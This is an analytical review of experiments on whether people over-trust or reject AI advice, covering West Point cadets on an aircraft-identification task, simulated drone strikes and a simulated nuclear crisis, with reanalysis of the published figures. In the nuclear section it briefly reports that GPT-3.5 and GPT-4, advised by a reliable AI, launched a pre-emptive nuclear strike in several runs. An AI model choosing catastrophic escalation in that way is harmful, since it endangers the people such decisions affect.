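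The type of task also matters. In their final study, Tully and colleagues asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do various tasks. Some rated tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, and others rated tasks that don't. People with lower literacy were more favourable to AI for the first kind of task, but the pattern reversed for the second. Matching the shape of a wing to a guide looks much closer to the second kind, so this result suggests that reliance would rise with knowledge in the aircraft task.

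These studies fitted straight lines, so they could have missed a pattern in which reliance rises and then falls as AI knowledge increases. A straight line can slope down if most of the sample is past the peak, so one negative result is compatible with the curve. But a single curve cannot easily explain why the slope changes direction with the task. The aircraft experiment's result may therefore be specific to similar tasks.

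Case studies of accidents also suggest that knowledge offers limited protection against automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors. Knowing how to operate a particular system differs from knowing about AI in general, but an officer who reviews targets would need both.

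The cadet study, which reused the aircraft task, is the closest thing to a replication. In rounds where the AI gave wrong advice that participants could have checked, their AI background did not predict whether they followed it. This is a more direct test of automation bias than the switching rate, but it does not test the curve because the researchers looked for a straight-line relationship, which could appear flat if errors rose and then fell. The analysis also covered only 870 rounds.

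Kahn and colleagues nevertheless use the curve to interpret their results, describing the cadets as further along it towards accurate calibration. Whether this is right depends on where the curve peaks. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a revised version of the index, or about 0.39 with the original weights. That is well past the peak in the plot of simple averages, but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, where switching should be highest. The cadets switched in 14% of the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23% for members of the public of similar age and education. This lower rate does not show which peak is right, because the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, had military training, and took the survey in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI.

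## Are military cadets less likely to follow wrong AI advice?

In one experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the aircraft task from the nine-country survey. The difference between the groups is probably real, and it grows when only the rounds in which a participant could have made the error are counted. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training explains it, but their data fit other explanations at least as well. They also report that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, but that figure seems to include many rounds in which there was nothing to reject.

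### The cadets and the comparison group

The researchers recruited through SS307, a compulsory introductory course in international relations, so the cadets invited were a fair cross-section by field of study. The course director emailed 529 cadets, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. Those who took part may have been keener or more careful than the rest.

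For comparison, the researchers reused answers from the 2022 survey, keeping only people who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This left 702 people across the nine countries. It matched the two groups on age and education, but not on much else.

| | Public (2022) | Cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
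| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| AI knowledge score | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Trust in AI score | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Kahn and colleagues revised the original AI background index for this study. Knowledge, familiarity and experience now count for a third each, and a degree in science or engineering adds to the experience score. They gave knowledge more weight because 33 of the cadets (14%) got full marks on both quiz questions, which almost nobody had managed in 2022. They also recalculated the public's scores with the revised index.

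The cadets and the public had almost the same overall trust in AI, but they differed on particular statements. Measured by net agreement (the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree), the cadets were more excited about AI than the public (79.5 against 61.6) and also more worried that it is dangerous (36.2 against 16.2). The statement closest to the aircraft task is that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Net agreement with it was 26.6 among the public and −6.9 among the cadets.

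Before the experiment, there were reasons to expect people in the military to rely on AI either more or less than civilians do. Officers might rely on it more because war forces them to decide quickly and many know too little about AI to see its risks. Cadets might rely on it less because they study military technology and decision-making and expect to use such systems when lives are at stake. Either way, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public.

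### One set of errors, three percentages

Kahn and colleagues counted 143 commission errors by the public and 20 by the cadets, all in the easier rounds with AI advice.

The paper first gives error rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, and later gives 18.2% and 8.3%. Both pairs of figures describe the same behaviour, but with different denominators.

The first pair of figures is based on 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which each group received any AI advice. In the public sample, 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the expected number is 702 × 5 × 4/9, or 1,560. The same calculation gives 524 for the cadets. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, so nobody could have made a commission error in them.

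The second pair comes from a regression that leaves those rounds out. Halving the denominators gives raw rates of 18% and 8%, almost exactly the adjusted figures. (The regression covers 870 rounds, not the 1,054 or so that halving would suggest, probably in large part because it omits people who answered "don't know" to the questions about AI.)

Even these rates include rounds in which the participant had made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. The paper doesn't report how often first answers were right in the easier rounds, but practice accuracy can serve as an estimate. On that estimate, the public's first answers would have been right in about 414 of the 796 rounds with wrong advice, and the cadets' in about 199 of 258.

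| Commission errors as a share of | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| those in which the AI was wrong (estimated) | 18% | 8% |
| those in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (estimated) | 35% | 10% |

The last row comes closest to what most people would mean by being misled by a machine. It shows a bigger gap than the published figures because the cadets were initially right more often, so more of their answers could change from right to wrong.

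Practice accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for accuracy in the test, since participants practised without a time limit and with the whole aircraft in view. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even if the cadets had only guessed in the test and all of the public's first answers had been right, the cadets' rate would still be slightly lower, at about 16% compared with the public's 18%.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The cadets made only 20 errors in these rounds, so at least 216 of the 236 cadets made none. The paper's first test of the difference gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every round as independent, although each participant contributed several. The regression accounts for this and gives weaker evidence of a difference, though it is still significant at the 5% level. Its coefficient for West Point is −0.937, with a standard error of 0.371.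 The corresponding 95% confidence interval puts the cadets' odds of making a commission error between about one fifth and four fifths of the public's.

### Did the cadets reject good advice too?

A group can avoid commission errors by ignoring all advice, so it matters whether the cadets accepted correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets did no better at this than the public, with algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice, and that both groups are far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

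That finding would matter because rejecting a correct warning can be as deadly as accepting a false one. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

But the counts behind these percentages are hard to believe. A participant can reject right advice only after giving a wrong first answer, and there can't have been enough of those to produce the counts.

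| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with right AI advice (estimated) | 796 | 258 |
| Wrong first answers expected in those rounds | 382 | 59 |
| Reported rejections of right advice | 718 | 229 |

The reported rejections could all be genuine only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in about 90% of these rounds. Guessing would give a wrong answer 50% of the time, and the cadets had been right 77% of the time in the practice rounds.

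The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted every round with correct advice as aversion unless the participant changed their answer to match it. Under that rule, a cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, learns that the AI agrees and keeps that answer counts as averse to algorithms. The paper's "correct reject" category probably has a similar problem. It would include rounds in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake and the participant kept their answer.

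This is an inference from the totals, and the paper's appendix does not break the counts down by first answer. Advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so 1,592 is also roughly the number of rounds, easier and harder combined, in which the AI contradicted someone in the public group. But the paper specifies the easier rounds, and under this second reading only about half of the 143 errors would fall in them, too few to produce the regression's rate of 18.2%. The second reading would not make the cadets' count plausible either, because at least 44% of their first answers in the contradicted rounds would have to be wrong, against an error rate of 23% in practice.

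The results change greatly when the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer are removed. If the AI was right in exactly half of the rounds, the public rejected about 80% of the right advice that contradicted their first answer, and the cadets rejected about 51%. These estimates are fragile, because each depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the AI was right in 52% of the rounds, they fall to 72% and 36%. They also depend again on practice accuracy. Still, they suggest that the cadets were less averse to right advice than the public, as the researchers had predicted and then thought they had disproved. A recount of only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer would settle the question.

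The same arithmetic somewhat supports the claim that the cadets were better calibrated. Across those two assumptions, the public switched to right advice in roughly 80 to 110 rounds and to wrong advice in 143. The cadets switched to right advice in roughly 30 to 40 rounds and to wrong advice in 20. So the AI's advice seems to have made the public's answers slightly worse and the cadets' slightly better, even though the cadets had fewer mistakes to correct.

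A recount would not fix another problem with the claim that aversion is more common than automation bias. Someone who never changes an answer would look extremely averse to algorithms, because they would reject all the right advice and follow none of the wrong advice. The comparison mostly shows that people kept their first answers more often than not. They did this with human advice as well, so it isn't evidence of distrust in algorithms. Psychologists have long found that people give other people's advice less weight than their own first opinion.

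(The test statistics for this comparison also don't follow from the published counts. The paper gives 683 for the public and 339 for the cadets, while the usual formula for the test it names gives about 383 and 174. All of these are far beyond the threshold for significance.)

### The description of the aid

The cadets responded more than the public did to how well tested the aid was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the message described "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it said the aid was still being tested. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%.

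These rates come from the paper's text, which gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The summary tables give rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Comparing conditions within one set of figures is therefore safer than relying on the absolute rates in either.

Kahn and colleagues connect the result to West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", which means expecting a system to be about as accurate as it is. The cadets responded sensibly to what the messages told them, but this could not have improved their answers because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

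Skill at the task could produce the same pattern without any special training in AI. Someone who is right 52% of the time might reasonably prefer even a half-tested algorithm to their own judgment, so the algorithm's description would make no difference to them. Someone who is right 77% of the time might expect a well-tested algorithm to be better than they are and an untested one to be worse. In the 2022 survey, too, Horowitz and Kahn found that the AI's description mattered mainly to people who had done well when practicing the task.

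### Did training cause the difference?

The researchers are more cautious about the training explanation early in the paper than in its conclusion. They first say that the results suggest training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they "cannot definitively prove" it. In the conclusion, they write that militaries with extensive training in decision-making and AI can reduce the risk of automation bias. Defense One stated the causal claim without this caution in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz is more careful in the article itself, saying that the study suggests training "could be effective" and that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

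Training is a reasonable guess, since West Point teaches every cadet to work with AI tools and chose "The Human and the Machine" as its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written before this experiment, Kahn and colleagues recommended training as one way to reduce the bias. Skitka's work for NASA also provides some experimental support, since participants who learned about commission errors made about a third fewer of them.

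The West Point experiment compared two groups of people who differed in training and in many other ways. It had no untrained cadets and did not measure the same cadets before and after a course, so it did not test the effect of training.

Training in AI specifically looks like a weak explanation for why the cadets switched less often than the public. If they had learned to be careful with AI, the gap should have been larger with AI advice than with human advice. But the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public with both AI advice (6.5% of rounds versus 12.1%) and advice from a human analyst (6.1% versus 11.1%). General training in decision-making could still explain the gap, as could anything else that makes people slower to change their minds.

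The regression also suggests that knowledge of AI does not explain why the cadets made fewer commission errors. The AI background index did not predict these errors. Controlling for it, along with attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, barely changed the West Point coefficient, which was −0.94 with these controls and about −0.96 based on the raw counts. However, knowledge of AI could still explain the gap if the index measures the wrong knowledge.

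The regression had no squared term for AI background, so it could have missed a hump like the one in the earlier study, but a hump would not explain the gap either. The earlier study's fitted curve, applied with the original weights and without degree subject, predicts that the cadets would switch about one percentage point more than the young members of the public, but they switched nine points less.

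#### Skill and sex

Better skill at the task is a more promising explanation. The public averaged only 52% in practice, so many of them probably couldn't use the guide to check the advice, even in the easier rounds. Some of what the paper codes as automation bias among the public may be people following the advice because they had no useful opinion of their own and no other help.

The lack of a significant effect of practice accuracy in the regression does not rule this out, for two reasons. First, five practice questions with two options each are a poor measure of skill, because someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Second, skill affects the error rate in two opposite ways, since more skilled people have more right answers to give up but give them up less often. Suppose one person's first answers are right half the time, and they give up a right answer for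 wrong advice in 30% of cases. Another person is right three quarters of the time and does so in 20% of cases. Both make commission errors in 15% of the rounds with wrong advice. The regression would show no difference between them, although the more skilled person is better at resisting bad advice.

Based on the 2022 survey, differences in skill and sex might account for roughly 2.4 points of the nine-point gap in switching between the cadets and the public. Switching after AI advice was 1.1 points lower for each additional correct practice answer, and the cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers than the public. Women switched about 3.5 points more often than men, and the share of women was 29 percentage points higher in the public group. A better measure of skill would probably raise the estimate, but skill and sex seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

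#### Year, country and effort

The two surveys were run three years apart, but Kahn and colleagues argue that they can still be compared. Identifying aircraft by shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, so people should be no better at it in 2025 than in 2022. The researchers also doubt that the average person, especially outside the United States, has learned much about AI since 2022. Even if the public has learned more, they argue, it hasn't had the training that West Point gives its cadets.

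The first of these points is about ability, while the experiment is about willingness to accept an AI's advice. That willingness may well have changed between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public had taken the survey, and by the time the cadets took theirs, many people had seen chatbots be useful and also give false information. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to this greater exposure.

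They add that they would expect the same results today, because even a somewhat better-informed public would still be at an early stage of the Dunning-Kruger curve. But their theory predicts that reliance on AI rises in the early stages, so a public sample from 2025 should follow the AI more than the original one did. In that case, the published gap between cadets and the public would be too small. If experience with chatbots has instead made people warier, the published gap would be too large.

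The regression also doesn't adjust for country, although the nine-country study did. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Comparing the cadets with only young Americans would help, but if the 702 people were spread evenly across the countries, only about 78 were American. They would have faced about 87 easier rounds with wrong AI advice and made perhaps 16 commission errors, which is nearly as many as the cadets made but too few for a precise answer.

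West Point also chooses whom to admit. The cadets took the survey at their course director's request, while the public took it for polling companies. Matching a wing to a picture is not hard for a university student with no time limit, so a practice score of 52% may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ability. If the cadets were trying harder, they would learn the guide better, check the AI's advice more often and read the sentence about testing, even without any instruction in automation bias.

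Future experiments could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. Researchers could test new cadets when they arrive and again after the AI curriculum, and compare them with civilian university students who take the same survey in the same year. A stronger test would give a lesson on automation bias to a random half of a class. Every participant should first practise until they can identify the aircraft reliably, so that a commission error means giving up a judgment they were capable of making.

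## What happens when the simulated choice is to kill or to launch?

The aircraft task ends with an identification, but two other experiments also ask participants whether to fire. In one, people deciding on simulated drone strikes changed their identification of the target in 58% to 67% of the cases where a robot disagreed with them. In the other, 31% of people advised by an AI with a perfect record launched a nuclear strike when the other evidence looked calm, compared with 9% of people who had no AI. Advice clearly influenced people in the first experiment and probably did in the second. But neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison, and participants in both had some reason to trust the machine's advice over their own judgment.

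### The drone task

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two preregistered experiments. They tested 135 undergraduates (average age 21) in a laboratory in the first and 423 American adults (average age 42) online in the second.

Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They then flew a simulated drone over 12 destinations, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. The researchers told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

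At each destination, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a tick, which meant enemies, and four had a tilde, which meant allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, then answered and rated their confidence again. After the robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, they fired a missile or withdrew, and they never found out whether they had been right.

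The task tested participants' memory for a symbol within a story about killing. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and say they designed it to create uncertainty and a sense of grave stakes.

The robot said it could process this kind of image but might make mistakes, though it actually processed nothing. The software made it disagree with each participant in six of the 12 trials, in a fixed order, regardless of the correct answer. Its advice was therefore right about half the time overall, as in the aircraft task. But when it disagreed, it was right only if the participant's first answer was wrong. First answers were right in 72% of trials in the laboratory and 65% online, so the robot's disagreement was correct only about 28% of the time in the laboratory and 35% online.

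### How often did people give way?

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of trials and the online participants did so in 67.3%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer (1.2% and 2.2%). Their decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, the students' final decision went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases, and the online participants' did in 66.7%.

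The 23% from the nine-country aircraft study also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, so the table compares all three groups on the same basis.

| | Aircraft task | Drone task, students | Drone task, online adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 30% | 35% |
| Switches as a share of contradictions | up to 46% | 58% | 67% |
| First answers that were right | about 53% (in practice) | 72% | 65% |

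If people in the aircraft task switched in 2% of the rounds where the advice agreed with them, as in the drone task, the 46% would fall to 44%. People in the drone task still gave way more often, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 23% and 67%.

The experiments don't show that the stakes explain the remaining gap. Holbrook and colleagues had no group that did the same memory task without the killing, so they couldn't measure what the killing added. The two tasks also differed in other ways, including whether participants could check what they had seen. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could look at the wing again, but in the drone task the symbol had gone and they had to rely on their memory of something shown for less than a second.

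Participants gave way to the AI in two thirds of the trials where they and the AI disagreed. This could mean that everyone gave way fairly often or that some people gave way every time. The Engineer's article *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports the result slightly differently, saying that two thirds of "subjects" let the AI influence them.

### What did it cost in accuracy?

In the trials where the robot disagreed, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. UC Merced's own account, *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% but doesn't mention that this applies to only half the trials. In the other half, the robot agreed and almost nobody changed their answer, so the students' accuracy over all 12 trials must have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

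The published figures also allow a rough estimate of which answers people gave up. Suppose first answers were right equally often whether or not the robot went on to disagree, which should be true on average because the researchers randomised the images. Let *a* be the share of contradicted trials in which a student dropped a right answer, and *b* the share in which a student dropped a wrong one. Then

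*a* + *b* = 58.3% (all reversals)

*a* − *b* = 18.3% (the loss of accuracy)

so *a* is 38.3% and *b* is 20.0%. Dividing by the share of first answers that were right and wrong, the students gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, which fits the paper's finding that people reversed wrong answers more readily.

The estimates from the cadet study that match this 53% were 35% for the young members of the public and 10% for the cadets.

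For the online experiment, the same calculation gives a result that conflicts with the paper's regression. Holbrook and colleagues report that when the robot disagreed, people reversed 67.3% of their answers and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Together, these figures imply that people reversed 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, but in the regression they were more likely to reverse wrong answers. Final accuracy would have been about 45% if people had reversed both kinds equally often, and about 52% with the difference the regression estimates. One of the published figures is probably wrong, or they come from different sets of trials. The advice made people less accurate in this experiment too, but the loss may be nearer 13 percentage points than 24.

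When the robot agreed with people who then kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on the 100-point scale. Counting how many people switched answers would miss this effect. The robot agreed as often with wrong answers as with right ones, so its agreement carried no information, but people who were wrong still became more confident in their mistakes when it agreed.

### Was it too much trust?

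Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour "overtrust". The term is correct if trust is measured against the robot's real accuracy, because the advice was random and a participant who knew that should always have ignored it.

The participants didn't know that, and deferring was fairly sensible given what they had been led to believe. Remembering which of two symbols was on a photograph is hard for a person and easy for a machine with a camera. The robot said it could process such images, turned towards them when they appeared, and agreed with the participant in the practice trial. The online participants rated its ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5, close to "good", and their own at 2.85, just below "fair". By the general rule for two-option tasks, people with those beliefs should have switched every time the robot contradicted them, so they switched too little.

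The researchers' reply is that participants had a clue. A robot that disagrees half the time might well be faulty, and people could have worked this out and stopped listening. I don't think the clue is as good as it looks. If the participant is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in a share of trials equal to

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*),

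which is exactly one half only if *p* or *q* is one half. Disagreement in half the trials is therefore a sign that one of the two is guessing, but it doesn't reveal which. Participants who felt unsure of themselves could easily have concluded that they were the one. And 12 trials are very few. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student in about four of them, and in six or more about once in six sessions.

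Holbrook and colleagues also argue that people gave way because they thought the robot competent, rather than merely to go along with it. People who rated the robot as more intelligent did reverse their decisions more often. But they gave those ratings after the task, when someone who had deferred to the robot six times had a reason to think well of it. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the ratings explain the deference or result from it. It also had no human partner giving the same random advice, so it can't show that the deference had anything to do with AI.

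One result is more encouraging for anyone worried about machine-nominated targets. People were more reluctant to abandon "ally" for "enemy" than the other way round. The odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer was "enemy", and for the decision about the missile the ratio was above two in both experiments. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that unreliable advice to do harm might sway people less than unreliable advice to hold back. (The enemy symbol was always a tick and the ally symbol always a tilde, so people may also have remembered one better than the other, but that would not explain why the difference was larger for the missile.)

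The paper ends with suggestions for reducing over-reliance, such as making people deliberate before they receive the advice. The experiment already included something close to this, since every participant took as long as they wanted over a first answer and committed to it before the robot gave an opinion. Participants still reversed their answers in most cases where the robot contradicted them.

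### Did a humanlike robot make a difference?

Half the students sat near a life-sized robot with a moving face, arms and torso, and the other half saw the same robot projected at the same height. The two groups deferred to the robot about equally often.

The online experiment compared three machines, and gave a small difference in the expected direction:

| | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|
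| Humanlike robot that talked and gestured | 67.9% |
| Box with cameras that talked in the same way | 68.9% |
| The same box, giving its verdicts as text | 65.1% |

Talking seems to matter more than having a face, if either matters at all. The 2.8-point gap between the humanlike robot and the silent box has a standard error of about 2.3 points, even before accounting for each person contributing six trials, so chance could easily have produced it. The paper reports a statistically significant effect, but its test compares how much people's behaviour changed between agreement and disagreement, so a difference in the rare switches after agreement can also affect the result.

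The 65.1% figure for the line of text is the more useful finding here. The talking robots put some social pressure on participants, objecting when they stuck to their answer and thanking them when they changed it. The text did neither, yet participants changed their answers almost as often, and most military decision-support software looks more like the text.

### The Petrov case and the nuclear experiment

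The nuclear experiment imitates a real false alarm from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right. According to the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, he doubted the warning because he understood that a real American strike would be massive, not just a few missiles. Writers on automation bias often ask what would have happened if another officer had trusted the machine.

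Tao Burga tried to answer this question in an undergraduate thesis at Brown University. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the thesis and degree in its staff profile, *Tao Burga*. The figures here come from *AI-nuclear integration*, Burga's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which links to the full manuscript.

The 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 early-warning indicators, ranging from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in enemy communications that might mean an attack was being prepared. They estimated the chance that North Korea would launch and decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each crisis, which left at most about four seconds per indicator.

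One of the three groups saw only the 25 indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment based only on those indicators. It supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher had controlled its content.

The first four crises were training, shown in random order, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the group the thesis calls "Robust AI", the AI's assessments matched the outcomes all four times. In the "Brittle AI" group, the AI failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a calm situation.

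In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators looked calm, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first. This is roughly Petrov's position. The important difference is that the participants decided whether to launch, whereas Petrov had to decide what to report to his superiors.

### A result that rests on eleven people

The summary gives the percentage of each group that launched in the fifth crisis. Only one way of dividing the 113 people into three groups fits all three percentages, and it also reproduces the p-value of 0.967 that Tao Burga reports for the difference between the second and third groups below. That division gives the following counts, shown with their uncertainty.

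| Group | Launched | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a perfect record | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |
| AI that had failed once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

If the AI had made no difference, about three people in the first group would have launched, so the finding depends on about eight more launches than that.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.03 when comparing the first group with the second and about 0.02 when comparing it with the third. This is moderate evidence of an effect, but the first p-value would have been about 0.06 if one of the 11 had not launched. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The summary describes a more than three-fold increase in launches, but the data are compatible with anything from a 10% increase to a twelve-fold one.

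Participants in this experiment did not give a first answer, so there are no switches to count. The nearest equivalent is the share of people who launched but would otherwise have held back, which is about a quarter, compared with 58% to 67% in the drone task. The comparison is loose because these participants could still read the indicators and the interval around the estimate is very wide, but the lower share might mean that people are more careful with nuclear weapons.

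Tao Burga also gave the survey to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the final crisis, neither model launched without the AI's advice. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are long out of date, and their answers are not evidence of how people behave.

### What were the participants responding to?

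The advised participants received a number and a recommendation to strike, from a source with a good record. The group without AI received none of these, so comparing the two groups can't separate their effects. A human analyst who had been right four times out of four might have persuaded just as many people. Tao Burga acknowledges this and accepts that "automation bias" may then be the wrong name for the result. The aircraft study gives reason to take this possibility seriously, because its participants switched about as often for a human as for an AI.

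Other research shows that nuclear choices shift easily even when no AI is involved. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes survey experiments by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues on a hypothetical war with Iran. Some people who rejected a nuclear strike when offered one bomb accepted it when the list also included a far deadlier one, because the first now looked mild. In a separate experiment, Sharon Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list included not launching as an option. If changing the list of options can shift these choices, a direct recommendation to strike probably can too, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

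The comparison between the two AI groups is cleaner, because both saw the same warning in the last crisis and differed only in whether the AI had failed before. The AI's record therefore caused the difference in their results, and it is sensible to adjust trust to a record. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate the AI is, and then sees it succeed four times in a row, should expect it to be right about five times in six (by Laplace's rule of succession, (4 + 1) / (4 + 2)). An AI might also detect a pattern in 25 indicators that a person with four seconds for each would miss.

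However, these participants could see the indicators, and the AI had no other information. A 67% risk didn't fit with calm indicators, so anyone who noticed the mismatch had good reason to doubt the AI. Most people in the group did hold back.

Across all the crises, human participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, only slightly below the AI's estimate of 67%. Someone who privately thought the risk was 30% and averaged that with the AI's estimate would have arrived at about 49% and not launched. Most people would have had to accept the AI's estimate almost in full to launch.

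But even participants who accept the 67% chance of attack must still decide whether to strike first, which would carry a 33% chance of starting a nuclear war against a country that wasn't going to attack. That is a moral and strategic judgment, and two people who trusted the AI equally could reasonably disagree about it. The thesis counts the extra launches as automation bias, though some of them may reflect participants' existing willingness to strike first.

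Of the participants, 68% reported no significant expertise, only about 7% (eight people) claimed some in nuclear security, and 9% had a military affiliation. Petrov's doubts came from knowing what a real attack would look like, and most of these participants had no such knowledge to weigh against the machine's output. Experts might have resisted more, but this experiment included far too few of them to tell.

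### Does seeing a failure protect people?

Participants who had seen the AI fail once launched no more often than those without AI. Tao Burga calls this a successful inoculation and recommends that anyone who works with such a system train on simulated failures. The idea is cheap and plausible, and this would be the most useful finding in the thesis if it proved true.

The test was easy, though. In the final crisis, the AI raised a false alarm in a calm situation, just as it had in training a few minutes earlier, so participants had practically rehearsed the right answer. It is less clear whether the lesson would last for months or carry over to a different fault, such as a system that misses a real attack.

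The experiment also can't show whether the inoculated group had learned to judge the AI's warnings or just to ignore them. Testing this would have required one more crisis, in which the AI correctly warned of a threat that was hard to see in the indicators. If the group had ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

I have found no missile-warning experiment from 2025 or 2026 that fills these gaps.

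Newer work on AI and nuclear warning is mostly theory. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), on the programme of an international studies conference in June, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards escalation by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. It draws on decision theory and reported uses of AI for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, not on an experiment. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop about the same problem.

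### Will familiarity make nuclear warning safer?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extends the argument about familiarity from individuals to nuclear-armed states. Strategic stability means that rival states feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz expects AI's effect on it to change as militaries gain experience, in three stages:

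1. **Automation bias.** People think the technology works better than it does. A military might trust an algorithm too much to detect missile launches, and a future Petrov might not question it.
2. **Trust gap.** Expectations fall, perhaps after accidents, while the technology keeps improving. Now the danger is that people ignore a good system, including one that could have exposed a false alarm.
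3. **Calibration.** With more knowledge and experience, people expect about as much from the technology as it can deliver.

Horowitz cites the nine-country study for the link between knowledge and over-trust. He concludes that training can reduce automation bias even in the early stages, and that generational change will help as more people use algorithms in daily life.

The study only weakly supports this. Besides the doubts about the curve itself, the curve goes from aversion to over-trust, while in the three stages over-trust comes first. The curve and the stages could both be true, because the curve compares individuals at a single moment and the stages follow a technology over time, but evidence for the curve isn't evidence for the stages.

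In the nuclear experiment, by contrast, only participants whose experiences with the AI had all been good followed it and launched. A single bad experience seems to have stopped the others. Which failures people have seen may matter more than how long they have used a system. A nuclear early-warning system could work for years without a visible failure. Tao Burga lists this among the reasons the bias might be stronger in reality, since operators would have had months or years of good experience instead of four rounds.

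Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who has written with Horowitz on the subject, writes in Breaking Defense (2025) that an AI system might predict well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data, after its record had led people to stop checking. In the thesis, the final crisis had the same format as the four before it, so participants could reasonably assume that the AI would keep performing well, but a real operator would have much less reason to do so. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

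Because attacks are rare, a system's good record also doesn't show that a given alarm is likely to be real. Suppose a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so that it is right on 99.9% of days. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a crisis raises the chance to one in 1,000, about half of the alarms are real. An operator who knew only that the system was 99.9% accurate would badly overestimate the share of real alarms in both cases.

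Horowitz allows for some of this. He suggests that a small trust gap might be a useful hedge against automation bias in missile-attack detection. He also argues that militaries have strong reasons to test these systems and keep people in control of them, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had already described the trust gap and automation bias as the two opposite risks, without putting them in a sequence.

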